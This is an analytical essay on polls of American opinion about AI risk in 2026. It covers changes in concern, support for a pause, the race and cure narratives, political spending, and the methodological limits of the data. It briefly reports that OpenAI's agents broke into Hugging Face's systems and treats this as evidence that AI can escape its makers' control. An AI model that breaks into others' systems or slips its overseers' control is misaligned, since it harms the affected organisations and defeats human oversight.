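July to September 2026 should have been a good test of whether warnings spread when events support them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%. The heads of several AI companies then called for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of these calls.

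That poll also contains one of the few questions that a pollster repeated in identical form at about the right time. According to The Straits Times, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August one was the same size, the margin of error on the difference is

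$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.39\times0.61}{1277}+\frac{0.36\times0.64}{1277}}\approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 percentage points. The true change could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of nearly seven points. August was also not a clean baseline, because the break-in had been in the news that summer. And the question was about AI's effect on society, so a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

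Support for a pause does not appear to have surged either. In the Politico survey, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue, according to The Blaze. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research, and YouGov's figures were 58% to 61%. The proposals differed, since the 2023 questions concerned an open letter from technology leaders and a narrower kind of pause. Still, if more people had come to believe that AI could destroy humanity, one might expect support for a pause to have risen too.

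In the CBS News survey, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing development would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer.

The timing of these polls may also have inflated the fear they recorded. The Politico, CBS and Reuters surveys all ran between 13 and 20 September, within two weeks of the resignation. Trippenbach and colleagues mention the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. An example is easiest to think of while it is in the news. If this raised the figures, they should fall when the same pollsters repeat the questions in a quieter month.

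### The race, the cures and the hoax

Reassurance stories remained popular during the same weeks, as shown by the CBS News survey, in which most respondents favored outpacing China. But when Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, while 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was.

These answers are compatible, because people can accept the race story and still rank safety above it. The second question also made safety easy to choose, since "safely and responsibly" mentions no downside. A harder question would be whether people would accept stricter safety rules if this meant that China took the lead. Until someone asks that repeatedly, nobody can say whether the race story has gained or lost strength since 2023.

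Most respondents in the CBS News survey expected medical breakthroughs from AI, which suggests that the story of cures has held up as well, even though pessimism outweighed optimism overall. More workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder, although they tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs.

Polls provide less evidence about the hype story, but they set an upper limit on how many people believe its strongest version, that the danger is nothing but a hoax. In the Politico survey, 37% of respondents did not report even a moderate risk to humanity, and some of them may have been unsure. In the Quinnipiac University poll, at most 27% were unconcerned about human survival. The strongest version was therefore probably a minority view in September 2026. A weaker version could be more popular, since people can think both that AI companies exaggerate and that AI is dangerous.

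The hype story may also work well in arguments even if it doesn't persuade most people. Anthis and colleagues point out that critics can quickly dismiss a claim about powerful AI by calling it a "marketing ploy", and that past scandals over exaggerated technology make this accusation more convincing. Critics can then question the speaker's motives instead of debating the technical claim.

### Money and political advertising

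Trippenbach and colleagues report that by late 2025, supporters of lighter AI regulation had followed the cryptocurrency industry's example and set up several super PACs for the 2026 midterms to help elect legislators inclined to avoid regulating AI. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate.

Such spending could spread the stories about China and cures, but a group that wants a friendly legislator can also pay for advertisements about crime or petrol prices that never mention AI. That could change AI policy without changing anyone's beliefs about AI. Advertisements on the other side need equal care, since the one about job losses made an unsupported forecast. To follow AI stories through the campaign, researchers would need to record both what each advertisement said about AI and what it cost.

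Even then, researchers could not just compare places with many advertisements to places with few, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close result. It would be better to compare neighbouring counties in different television markets, whose residents may be much alike but see different advertisements. If enthusiasm for the AI race grew only in the counties with more advertisements about China, the advertisements would be a likely cause.

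### Other reasons a story might spread

Real events probably explain much of what these records show. Searches followed deaths, Reddit posts followed model updates, and the polls of September 2026 followed a break-in and a resignation. Events can also make a belief more reasonable, as the break-in did for the belief that AI systems can escape their makers' control.

But events don't fully explain why these stories spread. YouGov's figure for extinction rose between 2023 and 2025, before the break-in, and concern about losing control was already widespread.

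Personal experience helps explain the spread of complaints about work, companions and data centres. The Straits Times reports that noise from data centres was angering neighbours before the midterms, although environmental risks had come last in the count of news coverage published in early 2025. Experience explains less about the fear of extinction, which nobody has lived through. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles, while a majority of the whole sample thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Regular use makes many hazards seem ordinary, so it might have been expected to reduce that fear.

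People's expectations about work may affect their other views of AI. CBS News found that those who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that daily worry was more closely linked to a general expectation of harm than to a belief in extinction. These are correlations, and a gloomy person may expect both unemployment and catastrophe, but they are still a reason to doubt that each story spreads separately.

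The fear in September 2026 may also have spread because people trusted those who voiced it. A researcher who leaves a well-paid job over a danger gives stronger evidence of sincerity than someone who signs a statement and goes back to work. Company leaders who ask for a slowdown appear to be arguing against their own commercial interest, which makes their warning harder to dismiss as marketing. A listener who cannot check the technical argument has good reason to consider who is making it and what they give up by making it, although sincere people can be wrong.

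Party seems to matter somewhat. The Blaze emphasises the similarity between left and right in the Politico survey, in which 17% of each thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But when people who saw a significant or moderate risk are included, the totals are 61% on the right and 72% on the left. Support for a pause differed by about as much, at 44% on the right and 58% on the left. CBS News found that views did not closely follow age or partisanship. Voters were less divided by party than one would expect if they were copying the president, who had dismissed the danger as a hoax.

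### Why these records cannot isolate ease

A researcher might try to settle the matter by measuring belief in each of the seven stories every month, along with how often people met each story and what had happened in the world. The simplest model would be

$$\text{belief}_{s,t}=a_s+b\,R_{s,t}+c\,E_{s,t}+\text{error}$$

where $s$ is the story and $t$ is the month. $R$ measures how often people met the story that month, $E$ measures events that support it, and $a_s$ is the story's usual level of belief.

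A story's simplicity hardly changes from month to month, so $a_s$ includes its effect, along with the effects of how frightening the story is, how plausible it is and how well it fits films people have seen. More months of data would improve the estimate of $a_s$ but would not separate these effects. Separating them would require comparing the stories with one another, and seven stories are far too few when they differ in so many ways.

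Repetition does change over time, but it changes along with events. News of Adam Raine's death was evidence that chatbots can be dangerous, and it also made the story familiar. Because $R$ and $E$ rose in the same weeks, we cannot tell from the data how much of the public's reaction to assign to each. Public reaction can also increase repetition, because editors publish more about a subject once they see that readers care about it.

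Researchers could partly solve this problem by comparing AI incidents of similar seriousness, some from quiet weeks and some from weeks when unrelated news, such as an earthquake or a royal funeral, pushed AI off the front page. If people later believe more strongly in the dangers illustrated by the incidents that received more coverage, the coverage itself probably made the difference. This comparison still would not separate the effect of feeling familiar with a story from the effect of the information in the extra reports. To isolate the effect of easy wording, researchers would need outlets that reported the same incident with the same facts in plainer or harder language, and readers who had not chosen their outlet for its style.
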